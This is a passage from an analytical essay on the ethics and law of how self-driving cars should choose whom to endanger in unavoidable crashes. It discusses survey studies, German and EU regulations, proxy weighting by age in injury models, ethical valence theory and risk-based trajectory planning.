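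Only the preference about social status clearly changed. People had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues accept that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that participants wouldn't want a car to act on.

The sliders could have biased people's answers, though, because each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Moving it to the middle meant contradicting those choices, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that some people left a slider near its starting point to stay consistent. Both teams still found that people want to save larger groups and don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. They disagree mainly about age.

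### Equal treatment needs a second rule

Neither team told participants what a car that treats people equally would do. Such a car could stay on course, toss a coin, or kill a man this time and a woman the next. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people want impartiality, meaning that certain facts about the victims do not influence the decision. Impartiality only rules out using those facts, so the car needs another rule to choose a manoeuvre.

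In one study, 102 people faced three dilemmas: whether to save a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. They could save either person or choose an impartial rule. Each dilemma appeared three times, with a different rule each time. Participants chose the rule 76 per cent of the time when it was to stay on course, 67 per cent when it was to pick at random and 61 per cent when it was to alternate.

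The answers also depended on who was at risk. Participants chose impartiality 90 per cent of the time for the man and woman, 74 per cent for the doctor and homeless person, but only 41 per cent for the child and elderly person. So 77, 61 or 41 per cent of people wanted a car to ignore age, depending on the wording. The sample in the last study was small, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain. Many people seem to like the idea of treating ages equally more than any particular way of doing it.

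A rule that is popular in one case can also have terrible results in another. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course. Swerving left would kill only the child, and swerving right would kill only the mother. Staying on course is impartial, but it kills one more person than necessary. A better rule would be to choose at random among the manoeuvres that kill the fewest people.

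### A procedure for using preferences

Public opinion is clearly too unstable to program directly. Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts a method from John Rawls, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. The collective version has four steps:

1. Collect the public's preferences.
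2. Screen out those that are biased or unreliable.
3. Compare the rest with several serious moral theories.
4. Adopt policies that both the public and the theories support.

In the second step, researchers check whether answers change with irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions, and whether participants understood the issue and had time to think. They also check that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they compare participants' answers with their behavior, for example in virtual reality.

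Unlike Rawls's method, the third step leaves moral theories as they are, because policymakers have to decide what cars will do without waiting for philosophers to agree. They look for policies that several theories support, and they drop a preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. Citizens' juries can discuss the issues first, and officials and experts then work from the public's views instead of their own. The result still has to go through the ordinary democratic process.

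Savulescu and colleagues use three theories to try this on three preferences that come from the Moral Machine results or are related to them. They add disability, which the Moral Machine didn't test, because a separate survey had found that people favoured non-disabled patients.

| Factor | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian ethics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Save more | Save more | Don't trade lives | Save more |
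| Sex | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Age | Save the young | Save the young if the gap is large | Ignore | Needs more discussion |
| Disability | Depends on its effect on well-being | May count if very severe | Ignore | Needs more evidence |

The procedure usefully stops people's mild preference for saving women from affecting the car, because no theory in the table supports that preference. Public opinion and two of the theories agree on saving the greater number. A strict believer in equal chances would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, but in a survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, only two of 109 people wanted to do that.

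The screening step, however, looks too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine's results robust partly because people gave similar answers whether they saw pictures or read descriptions. But adding a third option completely changes the answers about age, so those results should probably have failed the screening. Hölzer would also exclude surveys about choices that no car can make. Current systems can't reliably recognize a person's age, gender or social status, and sometimes can't even count the people in front of them.

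### Working through the case of age

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject. In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair suggest using human rights as a tie-breaker because, they argue, human rights express fundamental values that countries agreed on after a long and difficult process. Where the survey data come from a single region, they would use that region's human rights law.

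Paulo and Kirchmair's main example is age. The preference for the young was the third strongest in the Moral Machine, but 61.1 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted cars to ignore age. Ethical theories also conflict. Utilitarians would usually save the young, who have more life ahead of them, while Kantian ethics forbids the distinction. Since neither opinion nor theory settles the matter, they turn to the right to equality, which in most jurisdictions bans age discrimination, so the car should ignore age.

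The conclusion is reasonable, but Hölzer objects that Paulo and Kirchmair barely specify how to balance public opinion against moral theory. They say a policy has more support the more it reflects public preferences and agrees with moral theories. They don't say how much of one makes up for a lack of the other, or how close a result must be to count as a tie.

This gap can change the outcome. Suppose officials adopt a preference if most of the public and most of the three theories support it, reject it if neither does, and otherwise call it a tie. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 38.8 per cent would save the young, but two of the three theories lean towards saving them, at least when the age gap is large. Officials would then settle the tie by appealing to human rights, and the car would ignore age. In the 2025 study, 59 per cent would save the child, so the public and the theories agree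 and the car would spare the child. The outcomes differ because one answer was worded differently in the two surveys.

The choice of theories matters just as much. Savulescu and colleagues use the same reasoning as Harsanyi to count contractualism as supporting saving more people. Scanlon's and Leben's versions can instead require a car to protect one pedestrian rather than three. Replacing one respectable version of a theory with another could therefore turn majority support among the theories into minority support.

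A better solution is to use human rights as a veto instead of a tie-breaker. Officials would first remove any policy that violates human rights, then consult opinion and theory only about the rest. Age would then not affect the car's decisions, whichever survey was right. The drawback is that public opinion would have no influence on how age is treated, which Paulo and Kirchmair might not welcome, since they want ordinary people's views to count.

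Hölzer has two further doubts about the role of human rights. The right to equality may only repeat what Kantian ethics already says, which would count the same idea twice. Human rights may also rule out some policies without identifying the best of the rest. The law allows many distinctions by age, such as a minimum voting age, so a ban on cars making them still needs an explanation. That explanation is probably easier to give for life-and-death decisions than for voting, but it will be a moral argument rather than a survey result.

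### Does a majority make it right?

The most basic objection to relying on public opinion is that what people prefer doesn't show what is right. Even if most people would spare the young, it doesn't follow that cars should. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair discuss a version of this objection from the philosopher John Harris, who compares the Moral Machine to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would like.

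Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, has replied that the team never meant to let a poll decide, and that it included social status and fitness partly to make clear that nobody should follow the results blindly. Savulescu and colleagues go further, arguing that if philosophers' intuitions count as evidence, the public's should as well. Moral theories also rest on intuitions about cases, they argue, usually those of a few philosophers, and experiments suggest that wording influences philosophers' judgements too.

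This is a fair point against philosophers who dismiss surveys, but it doesn't show that public opinion is reliable. Majorities once accepted slavery and the subordination of women, as Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing public preferences with several ethical theories should catch many such errors, but not those the theories share.

Public opinion matters more when the question is what a government may legitimately do. Suppose that, when several policies are morally acceptable, a government should normally choose the one its citizens prefer. A survey measures only preferences, but combined with this principle it can help show what the government ought to do. We first need a separate argument about which policies are morally acceptable, because a survey can't determine that.

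The principle also needs an exception for majorities that vote to put the danger on someone else. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair give the example of a population that is 70 per cent elderly and votes for cars to spare the elderly. We learn little from that vote except who is in the majority. A rule that favours the larger group in a crash is different, because nobody belongs permanently to the smaller group. But even this rule can work against people who walk more than others if it sends cars onto pavements.

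The public is better suited to choosing between impartial rules. If a car must hit one of two strangers and can't reduce the harm, staying on course and choosing at random both have respectable defenders, and neither rule depends on who the strangers are. The 102 people in the 2025 study preferred staying on course. A government could ask a much larger and more representative group the same question, and include the case of the mother and child so that people see the harm each rule can cause.

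## Should an algorithm rank human lives?

A car that stays on course or chooses at random doesn't have to compare the people it might hit. Most other rules require some comparison, and critics often reject them all as "ranking lives". But the phrase covers at least four practices. Suppose a car can't stop, and there are people both ahead of it and to one side:

- It could count lives, and swerve because three people are ahead and only one is to the side.
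- It could weigh personal characteristics, and swerve because the person ahead is a child.
- It could favour the people inside it over the people outside, or the other way round.
- It could favour people who kept the traffic rules, and steer at someone who crossed on red.

Someone can consistently accept one of these ways of ranking lives and reject the others. German and EU rules ban cars from weighing personal characteristics and from putting their occupants first. They leave open whether a car may count lives or consider who broke traffic rules.

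### The German and EU rules

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The Commission knew that damage to property can also hurt people, for example if a crash cuts off a city's power, but it preferred a simple rule that works in most cases to a complete one that no car could follow. According to Rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one life and another so that it is "ethically unquestionable". Rule 9 has four parts:

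1. It prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
2. "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another."
3. "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
4. People involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't.

These were only recommendations, but the German parliament made some of them binding in 2021. Under section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, a vehicle that drives itself must have an accident-avoidance system that:

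- (a) aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) considers the importance of different legal interests when it can't avoid harming one or another, and gives human life the highest priority; and
- (c) gives no further weight to personal characteristics when every alternative endangers human life.

The bill behind the act, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. The government said it chose general limits because any list of solutions to particular dilemmas would have gaps.

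Under a 2022 decree reproduced on the German traffic-law website Verkehrslexikon, a car that could save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside must not prioritize protecting the occupants over protecting those people.

The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, have similar provisions in Annex II. Under point 2.1.1.1, when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Point 2.1.1.2 prohibits prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside. Under point 2.1.2, the vehicle's strategy "should" take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved, which is weaker wording than the "shall" in the other two points. The Commission left all three points unchanged when it amended the regulation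 in March 2026.

| Basis for ranking | Ethics Commission | German act and decree | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Personal characteristics | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Inside or outside the car | People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't | Outsiders must not rank below occupants | Outsiders must not rank below occupants |
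| Keeping traffic rules | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The biggest gap in the law is whether a car should weigh the number of lives at stake. Both the German act and the EU regulation require cars to reduce harm or risk, which could be read as an instruction to hit fewer people. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, finds that the German act contains neither a general ban on offsetting lives nor a duty to save the larger group. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, think it plausible that the act follows the Ethics Commission and the Constitutional Court in rejecting such offsetting, but they want a clear statement on the question.

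Kirchmair's reading fits the text better. Parliament adopted the Commission's ban on distinguishing between people by personal characteristics but left out the adjacent ban on offsetting victims against one another. The 2022 decree requires a car to avoid collisions by braking, or by swerving if that endangers nobody inside or outside the car. This provision therefore doesn't require a car to swerve at one person to save three, but the decree doesn't clearly forbid it either.

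Kirchmair found no rule on moral dilemmas in US federal or state law as of 2023. Arizona law, for example, requires that if a car's driving system fails, the car must reach a "minimal risk condition", which lowers the risk of a crash. But the law doesn't specify whom the car should spare if it can't avoid one. The general benchmark in UN Regulation 185 is a competent and careful driver, but two such drivers could choose differently, so the benchmark alone can't determine whom to spare.

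### Counting lives

The simplest argument for counting lives is that it treats everyone as equal. A car can save three people instead of one without ranking any of the three above the person it hits. If it ignored numbers, the second and third people would make no difference to what it did.

The main objection in German law is that sacrificing some people to save others violates human dignity, which was also the reasoning behind the hijacked-aircraft ruling. According to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars read Article 1 of the constitution, which declares dignity inviolable, as a strict ban on offsetting lives. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted lawmakers to respect the ruling, and added that nobody owes others so much solidarity that they must die for them.

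But the Commission also saw a difference between shooting down a plane and programming a car. It thought that programming cars to minimize the number of victims could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure", because everyone would then benefit in advance. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. One of its members makes the same distinction in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview on the Technical University of Munich's website.

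However, this anonymity ends once the car detects the person it will swerve at, whereas a doctor giving a vaccine still doesn't know whom it will harm. Supporters of counting can reply that the car only carries out a decision made months earlier. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the choice happens when someone writes the program or when the car turns.

The Commission didn't reach full agreement. It refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, but thought it reasonable to choose the option that kills the fewest people when several are "already imminently threatened". It didn't define that phrase, though whether a car may minimize deaths depends on it.

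Suppose five people are standing across the lane, and the car can move half a metre and hit only two of them. The car would have hit those two anyway, so the manoeuvre makes nobody worse off, and even a strict opponent of offsetting could accept it. But if three people are in the lane and one is on the pavement, swerving kills someone who was safe, and the last part of Rule 9 seems to forbid it. The difficult case lies between these, when the one person is in the next lane and shares the general danger of being on the road, but wasn't in this car's path.

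Kirchmair uses the right to life to argue for counting lives. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks, so they must regulate traffic, for example with alcohol limits. Kirchmair argues that states must also regulate how cars crash now that programmers can decide this in advance, because private companies have no right to make life-and-death decisions for other people. Any rule the state chooses will let some people die whom a different rule would have saved. If the rule ignores numbers, more people die. The duty to protect life may therefore favour saving the larger group, even when the smaller group is almost certain to die.

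Kirchmair thinks Article 2 of the Convention arguably neither prohibits nor requires counting lives, and that a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights would probably be needed to settle the matter. The Austrian legal scholar Iris Eisenberger thinks the same article makes it inadmissible to write an algorithm that kills the smallest number of people.

Article 2 also lists the purposes for which a state may use deadly force, such as defending someone against unlawful violence or making a lawful arrest, but none of them fits a car crash. Kirchmair points to a case about the Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces released a gas that endangered both the hostages and the hostage-takers. The Court found that using the gas didn't violate the right to life, mainly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. But as Kirchmair concedes, the gas was also meant to save the hostages,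 while the swerve does nothing to help the person on the pavement.

Kirchmair's other reply to the dignity argument is that a car usually compares chances of avoiding harm, whereas shooting down a plane means killing everyone on board. This reply works better for a single crash than for a whole fleet. In the earlier crash on the bend, swerving gave the person on the pavement a 70 per cent chance of dying. If the same crash happened 1,000 times, a rule that required swerving would kill about 700 people on pavements and prevent about 1,200 deaths in the lane. The people who wrote the rule could predict these totals quite accurately, though they wouldn't know who the victims would be.

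Kirchmair also notes that the law already distinguishes between larger and smaller numbers of deaths. It punishes genocide differently from murder and permits an attack in war only if civilian deaths are in proportion to the military advantage. These examples don't settle the dispute, because someone can think five deaths are worse than one and still deny that we may kill one person to prevent the five, as most people do in the footbridge case.

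The case for choosing the smaller number of deaths is weakest when it means hitting people who would otherwise have been safe. A car could therefore reasonably compare numbers when everyone at risk is already in the road, but not steer onto a pavement to reduce the total. More people would die in some crashes under this compromise, and lawmakers should say so if they adopt it.

### Age, sex and other characteristics

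Age has more serious defenders as a criterion than any other personal characteristic. They can argue that a child stands to lose more years of life. They can also argue that age differs from sex or ethnicity because most of us are young and later old, so a rule that protects the young would favour us early in life and disadvantage us later.

Opponents can reply that a pensioner may value ten remaining years as much as a child values seventy, and that the state shouldn't treat anyone's life as worth less because part of it is over. It is also unclear whose view of age should count. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that some cultures give more importance to the elderly and others to the young. If manufacturers followed local opinion, the same pensioner could have higher priority in one country than in another.

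A ban on weighing age also doesn't change the number of deaths when a car must kill either a child or a pensioner. But a ban on considering how many people would die can lead to several extra deaths in a single crash. That may be one reason lawmakers have found it easier to agree on personal characteristics than on numbers. People who count years of life instead of deaths have a stronger objection to the age ban, because a child usually has more years left to live.

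### Inside and outside the car

A Mercedes representative announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. Kirchmair reports that the German decree's provision on passengers was a response to this statement and became known as the "Mercedes rule".

The best argument for favouring passengers is that choosing to sacrifice yourself is different from having someone else make that choice for you. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving imagines a driver on a hillside road who finds children playing ahead and can save them by driving over the edge. A human driver can choose to take that risk, but if a programmer makes the choice, the passenger's death is someone else's decision, even if it is the morally correct one. The Commission therefore held that self-protection doesn't automatically rank below the protection of innocent people. Evans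 and colleagues add that passengers may see the car as acting for them, and that we don't usually blame people for being partial to their own families.

This argument shows why a car shouldn't treat its passengers as expendable. It doesn't show that the car may kill the children to protect its passengers, since the children haven't agreed to be sacrificed either. Equal treatment is easier to defend to both sides, although it doesn't give both sides the same chance of being hit. A car that gave every life equal weight would often drive into a wall rather than a pedestrian, because its passengers, protected by belts, airbags and a metal frame, would be more likely to survive.

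The German and EU provisions prohibit a car from ranking outsiders below its occupants, but not from ranking them above. A manufacturer could therefore put pedestrians first without breaking this rule, though the surveys of potential buyers suggest that few manufacturers would want to.

### People who broke the rules

Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and only one of them crossed on red. The one who waited for green could reasonably complain about having to die because someone else ignored the light. Lawfulness was also the only characteristic that most survey participants wanted cars to consider when given the option to have cars ignore it.

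The objection is that the usual penalty for jaywalking is a small fine, whereas a car that took the violation into account would impose a deadly penalty. It would also do so without a trial to establish whether the person had an excuse, such as being a child or running away from an attacker.

Supporters can reply that they don't want to punish anyone, only to avoid shifting the danger to an innocent person, but that is a different rule from ranking people by their conduct. If the jaywalker is ahead and the law-abiding pedestrian is on the pavement, the car should stay in its lane under either rule. If their positions are reversed, the car should swerve at the jaywalker under the conduct rule, but stay in its lane under the rule against shifting danger to bystanders. This second rule is easier to apply because it depends only on where people are, not on how they got there.

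German law doesn't clearly settle whether a car may count jaywalking against a pedestrian. Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether obeying a traffic rule on one occasion is a personal characteristic comparable to age or gender. It probably isn't, since the German government's examples are all lasting or physical traits rather than actions. The ban in section 1e(2) may therefore not protect jaywalkers, but that doesn't mean a car may target them.

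Helmets make the problem harder because they are evidence of both how responsibly a rider behaves and how badly the rider would be hurt. Evans and colleagues discuss Noah Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Minimizing injury would mean hitting the rider with the helmet, which would discourage people from wearing helmets. Hitting the other rider instead seems to punish that rider for breaking the law. Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to ignore helmets, even though they clearly affect the injuries.

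### Ranking by proxy

The helmet example shows how a car can rank people without being instructed to. Software that minimizes expected harm has to predict how badly each person would be hurt. Elderly people are more likely to suffer severe or fatal injuries in a crash, so using age makes the prediction more accurate. Body size can matter too, because a pedestrian's injuries depend on which part of the body the bonnet strikes.

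Suppose a car can steer towards one of two pedestrians, aged 30 and 75. It has a 50 per cent chance of hitting whichever one it steers towards and no chance of hitting the other. The injury figures below are made up.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being hit if the car steers that way | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of severe injury if hit | 10% | 30% |
| Expected severe injuries | 0.05 | 0.15 |

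With equal chances of a collision, the car will steer towards the younger person every time, even though nobody wrote a rule that favours the elderly. It would do so even if it were certain to hit the younger person, because 1 × 0.10 is still less than 0.15.

The size of this priority depends on the formula for harm. Evans and colleagues define harm as the person's change in speed on impact, divided by one minus the probability of severe injury. If the impact changes each pedestrian's speed by 8 metres per second, the harm is 8/0.9 = 8.9 for the younger person and 8/0.7 = 11.4 for the older one. Multiplying by the 50 per cent chance of a collision gives expected harms of 4.4 and 5.7. The car therefore steers towards the younger person, but it would steer towards the older one if the chance of hitting the younger rose above 64 per cent.

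Changing the unit of harm can reverse the ranking. Suppose one in five severe injuries is fatal, and the two people have 50 and 12 years left to live. Steering towards the younger person then loses 0.5 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.50 years of life on average, while steering towards the older one loses 0.5 × 0.06 × 12 = 0.36. If an engineer replaced "severe injuries" with "years lost", the car would steer towards the older person instead of the younger one.

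Both cars' software compares only injuries, but that doesn't show that the cars avoid ranking people. If the two pedestrians swapped ages and nothing else changed, the car would steer the other way. Age therefore affects how much weight each person's safety receives, and point 2.1.1.1 prohibits "any" weighting by age, whatever its purpose. Body size and frailty plausibly fall under "physical constitution" in the German government's list.

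Point 2.1.2 seems to conflict with this, because it calls for manufacturers to consider vulnerability. The two points are consistent if vulnerability refers to the type of road user, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and not to the individual. Evans and colleagues suggest that such categories might satisfy the German ban, but the categories are rough. In the injury data Evans and colleagues use, car occupants reach the threshold for severe injury at a speed change of about 20 km/h when another vehicle hits the driver's side. The figure for pedestrians is 25 km/h, though the two figures use different injury scales.

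A manufacturer that follows this reading would use the same injury curve for every pedestrian. The two pedestrians in the example would then tie, and choosing between them at random would cause an average of 0.10 severe injuries per crash instead of 0.05, or one extra severe injury in every 20 such crashes. That is a real drawback, but using different curves would make young and healthy people targets because they are more likely to recover, just as the car in Goodall's example would aim at the person wearing a helmet.

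Deleting the age field from the software isn't enough to prevent this. A learned model could infer age from someone's height, posture or walking frame. A regulator could test for it by replacing one simulated pedestrian with another of a different age and checking whether the car changes course. The data behind a supposedly neutral model also need checking. The occupant data that Evans and colleagues use cover only people aged 16 to 55, so a curve based on them could underestimate the danger to children and the elderly.

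### Graded claims

Evans and colleagues propose making such rankings explicit. In their *ethical valence theory*, every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a *valence*, a rank that represents how important the public thinks it is to protect someone like them. A *moral profile* determines how the car balances these claims and valences against its duty to its passengers.

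In their example, young pedestrians have the highest valence, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. They describe two profiles:

- *Risk-averse altruism* protects the person with the highest valence, unless this puts the car's own passengers at severe risk.
- *Threshold egoism* protects the car's passengers, unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

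A car with one young and two adult passengers can't avoid a crash. It can go straight and hit a young pedestrian, swerve left into an oncoming car with one young and one old occupant, or swerve right into a wall. The results depend on the car's speed.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

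At 54 km/h, the "altruistic" car runs over the young pedestrian and the "egoistic" one drives into the wall. This happens because every option is severe for someone, so each profile's exception applies. The altruistic car can't save the pedestrian without severe risk to its passengers, so it chooses the option with the least expected harm to the passengers.

Evans and colleagues assume a manoeuvre can go wrong. If the car aims for the pedestrian, its passengers face a 10 per cent chance of hitting the oncoming car, with a harm of 8.77, and a 10 per cent chance of hitting the wall, with a harm of 15.80. In the model, hitting the pedestrian does not harm the passengers. Their expected harm is therefore 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46, compared with 7.02 if the car aims for the oncoming vehicle and 12.64 if it aims for the wall.

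The theory usefully separates how badly someone would be hurt from how much the public wants to protect them, so a critic can see which of the two decided the outcome. It also allows some loyalty to passengers without making it absolute. But its sharp thresholds are hard to justify. The model treats a frontal impact as severe above 7.78 metres per second, so a tiny increase in speed can make the altruistic car switch from protecting the pedestrian to protecting its passengers.

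Both profiles also conflict with current rules. Ranking people by age is illegal in Germany and under the EU regulation. Evans and colleagues partly anticipate this when they discuss the German Commission's ban. Threshold egoism openly puts passengers first. Even risk-averse altruism seems to put the pedestrian second at 54 km/h, since it lets the car kill a pedestrian to spare its passengers a severe crash.

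Removing only age from the ranking wouldn't solve this. If pedestrians ranked first and all vehicle occupants ranked equally, the people in the oncoming car would no longer outrank the egoistic car's passengers. At 54 km/h, either swerve would leave the pedestrian with the same expected harm, 1.57. If the car broke the tie in its passengers' favour, it would hit the oncoming car instead of the wall and injure two more people. A lawful version would also have to give the people in both cars equal weight.

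It would also need a clearer position on numbers. Evans and colleagues say the car should compare individual claims without adding them together. But when they rank groups, they prefer the one with more high-ranking members. If everyone in two groups had the same valence, this rule would favour the larger group, which is a form of counting lives.

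## How can a vehicle choose when outcomes are uncertain?

In a trolley case, the person at the switch knows who is on each track and that the trolley will kill anyone it hits. A car's software has only estimates, so it has to compare risks rather than known outcomes. It might put the chance of hitting a pedestrian at 30 per cent, for example, when the shape ahead may not be a pedestrian.

### Are trolley cases too simple?

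Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that trolley cases misrepresent how driverless cars work. A car makes a long series of small choices rather than one choice with a known result, and after each one it updates its estimate of what is around it from imperfect sensor data. If engineers train the software by rewarding good outcomes, it needs hundreds or thousands of practice runs to learn what to do in a dilemma. Roff writes that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help", because someone has to decide beforehand which outcome earns the reward.

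The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that such dilemmas will occur often. As Krügel (2024) summarizes the argument in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a dilemma requires both an unavoidable crash and a car that still has enough control to choose what it hits, and these two conditions rarely occur together.

Goodall describes a crash that comes close to meeting both. A car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus drifts into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past avoids a crash only if the bus corrects its course in time, which is unlikely. The car has some control and no safe option, but unlike the person at the switch, it can't predict with certainty what will happen, because that depends on the bus.

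Defenders of trolley cases reply that the simplicity is deliberate. Roff quotes Patrick Lin, who thinks the cases isolate the questions of whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Paulo and Kirchmair similarly call the trolley problem a "laboratory of the mind" in their book, and set aside the chance that a crash will kill someone as a separate matter. Hölzer finds this unsatisfying in a book that advises policymakers, because a law for real cars has to specify how much probabilities count and how to weigh a likely broken leg against an unlikely death.

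Both sides make assumptions about how people judge risks, which Krügel tested in three online studies with 1,011 Americans. In the ordinary trolley case, 92 per cent would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1 per cent chance of getting out of the way, 91 per cent would still divert it. Support then fell gradually as that chance rose to 20, 50 and finally 80 per cent, at which point 49 per cent would still divert the trolley.

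With an 80 per cent chance of escape, both choices have the same expected number of deaths. Leaving the trolley alone kills 5 × 0.2 = 1 person on average, and diverting it kills one for certain. Participants split almost evenly at the point where someone who only counted expected deaths would be indifferent.

In the third study, an empty self-driving car had to pass close to either five road workers or one. The chance of hitting the one worker was 1 per cent, and the chance of hitting the five ranged from 1 down to 0.2 per cent. The answers followed almost the same pattern as before. Adding uncertainty therefore doesn't seem to change people's moral judgements abruptly, although some critics had expected it to. Trolley cases can still help show whether the number of people at risk matters, but a car also needs a way to combine that number with the probability of harm.

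### How a planner scores its options

Goodall suggested a simple way to do this in 2014. For each path the car could take, list the possible outcomes, multiply the severity of each by its probability, and add up the results:

*f*(path) = Σ severity(outcome) × P(outcome, given the path)

The car takes the path with the lowest score. Goodall thought that estimating the probabilities was the harder technical problem and that assigning the severities was the harder moral one, because it means putting death, injury and property damage on one scale.

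Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, implemented this idea in working software. The planner generates many possible trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point. It then estimates the risk to every road user on each trajectory, discards the unacceptable ones if it can, and follows the one with the best score. It repeats the process moments later with new sensor data.

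To estimate the chance of a collision, a neural network predicts where each road user is most likely to go and how far they might stray from that path. The harm from a collision depends mostly on how suddenly it changes a person's speed. When road users A and B collide, the change for A is

Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × (their relative speed)

where *m* is mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10 = 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. A curve fitted to American crash data then converts this change into a harm score between 0 and 1, based on the probability of a severe injury. There is one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. Neither uses personal characteristics such as age.

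The planner multiplies the harm by the collision probability to get a person's risk at each moment of the trajectory. It uses the highest of these values as the person's overall risk, because adding them would count the same collision several times.

If *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the risks to the *n* people involved, the planner's cost for risk is

cost = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*D*

The weights *w* determine how much each term matters:

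- *B* is the average risk, (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ)/*n*. Minimizing it is the same as minimizing total risk.
- *E* is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over every pair. It penalizes trajectories that put most of the danger on one person.
- *M* is the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1. Since harm scores are below 1, a larger *γ* makes this term smaller.
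- *D* is a deduction for responsibility. If someone is partly to blame for the danger, the planner ignores a share *r* of their risk when it works out the average.

The share *r* is always below 1, so everyone's safety carries some weight in the calculation. To assign *r*, the planner works out where each road user could legally go. A pedestrian hit outside that area bears some responsibility. Motorists also get a small share for bringing a heavy machine onto the road, and a driver who runs into the car in front is responsible because they could have kept their distance. The published formula for *D* doesn't divide by *n*, but it should. Otherwise, with three people at risk, the car would lower its cost by endangering anyone more than a third to blame.

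The planner also has a cap on acceptable risk. The car may follow a trajectory that exceeds the cap only if every alternative does too. For example, it might stay behind a group of cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the cap. The planner normally considers travel time and comfort as well as risk, but in an emergency with no acceptable trajectory, it considers only risk.

### Brake or swerve?

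Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. If the car brakes in its lane, it may still hit the pedestrian, and the vehicle behind may hit the car. If it swerves, it will probably miss the pedestrian but may hit a lamp post or a cyclist. The table gives made-up estimates of the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause.

| Person at risk | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 30% × 0.4 = 0.12 | 5% × 0.2 = 0.01 |
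| Occupant | 20% × 0.1 = 0.02 | 30% × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 10% × 0.6 = 0.06 |

Different rules give different answers:

| Rule | Brake | Swerve | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total expected harm | 0.14 | 0.16 | Brake |
| Lowest expected harm to the worst-off person | 0.12 | 0.09 | Swerve |
| Smallest average difference between people (*E*) | 0.08 | 0.053 | Swerve |
| Mildest worst injury, ignoring probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | Brake |

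The second and fourth rules are both supposed to protect whoever is worst off, but they lead to different choices here. The second is based on the highest expected harm to any one person, which is the pedestrian's if the car brakes. The fourth is based on the worst injury anyone could suffer, which is the cyclist's if the car swerves. Geisslinger and colleagues use the fourth rule.

The planner's choice also depends on its settings. With equal weights, the exponent *γ* set to 1 and nobody to blame, braking scores 0.53 and swerving towards a cyclist scores 0.71 (lower is better), mostly because of the term for the worst injury. If *γ* is 8, that term almost disappears and swerving scores slightly better than braking, at 0.123 to 0.127. Few members of the public would guess that this exponent could change what the car does.

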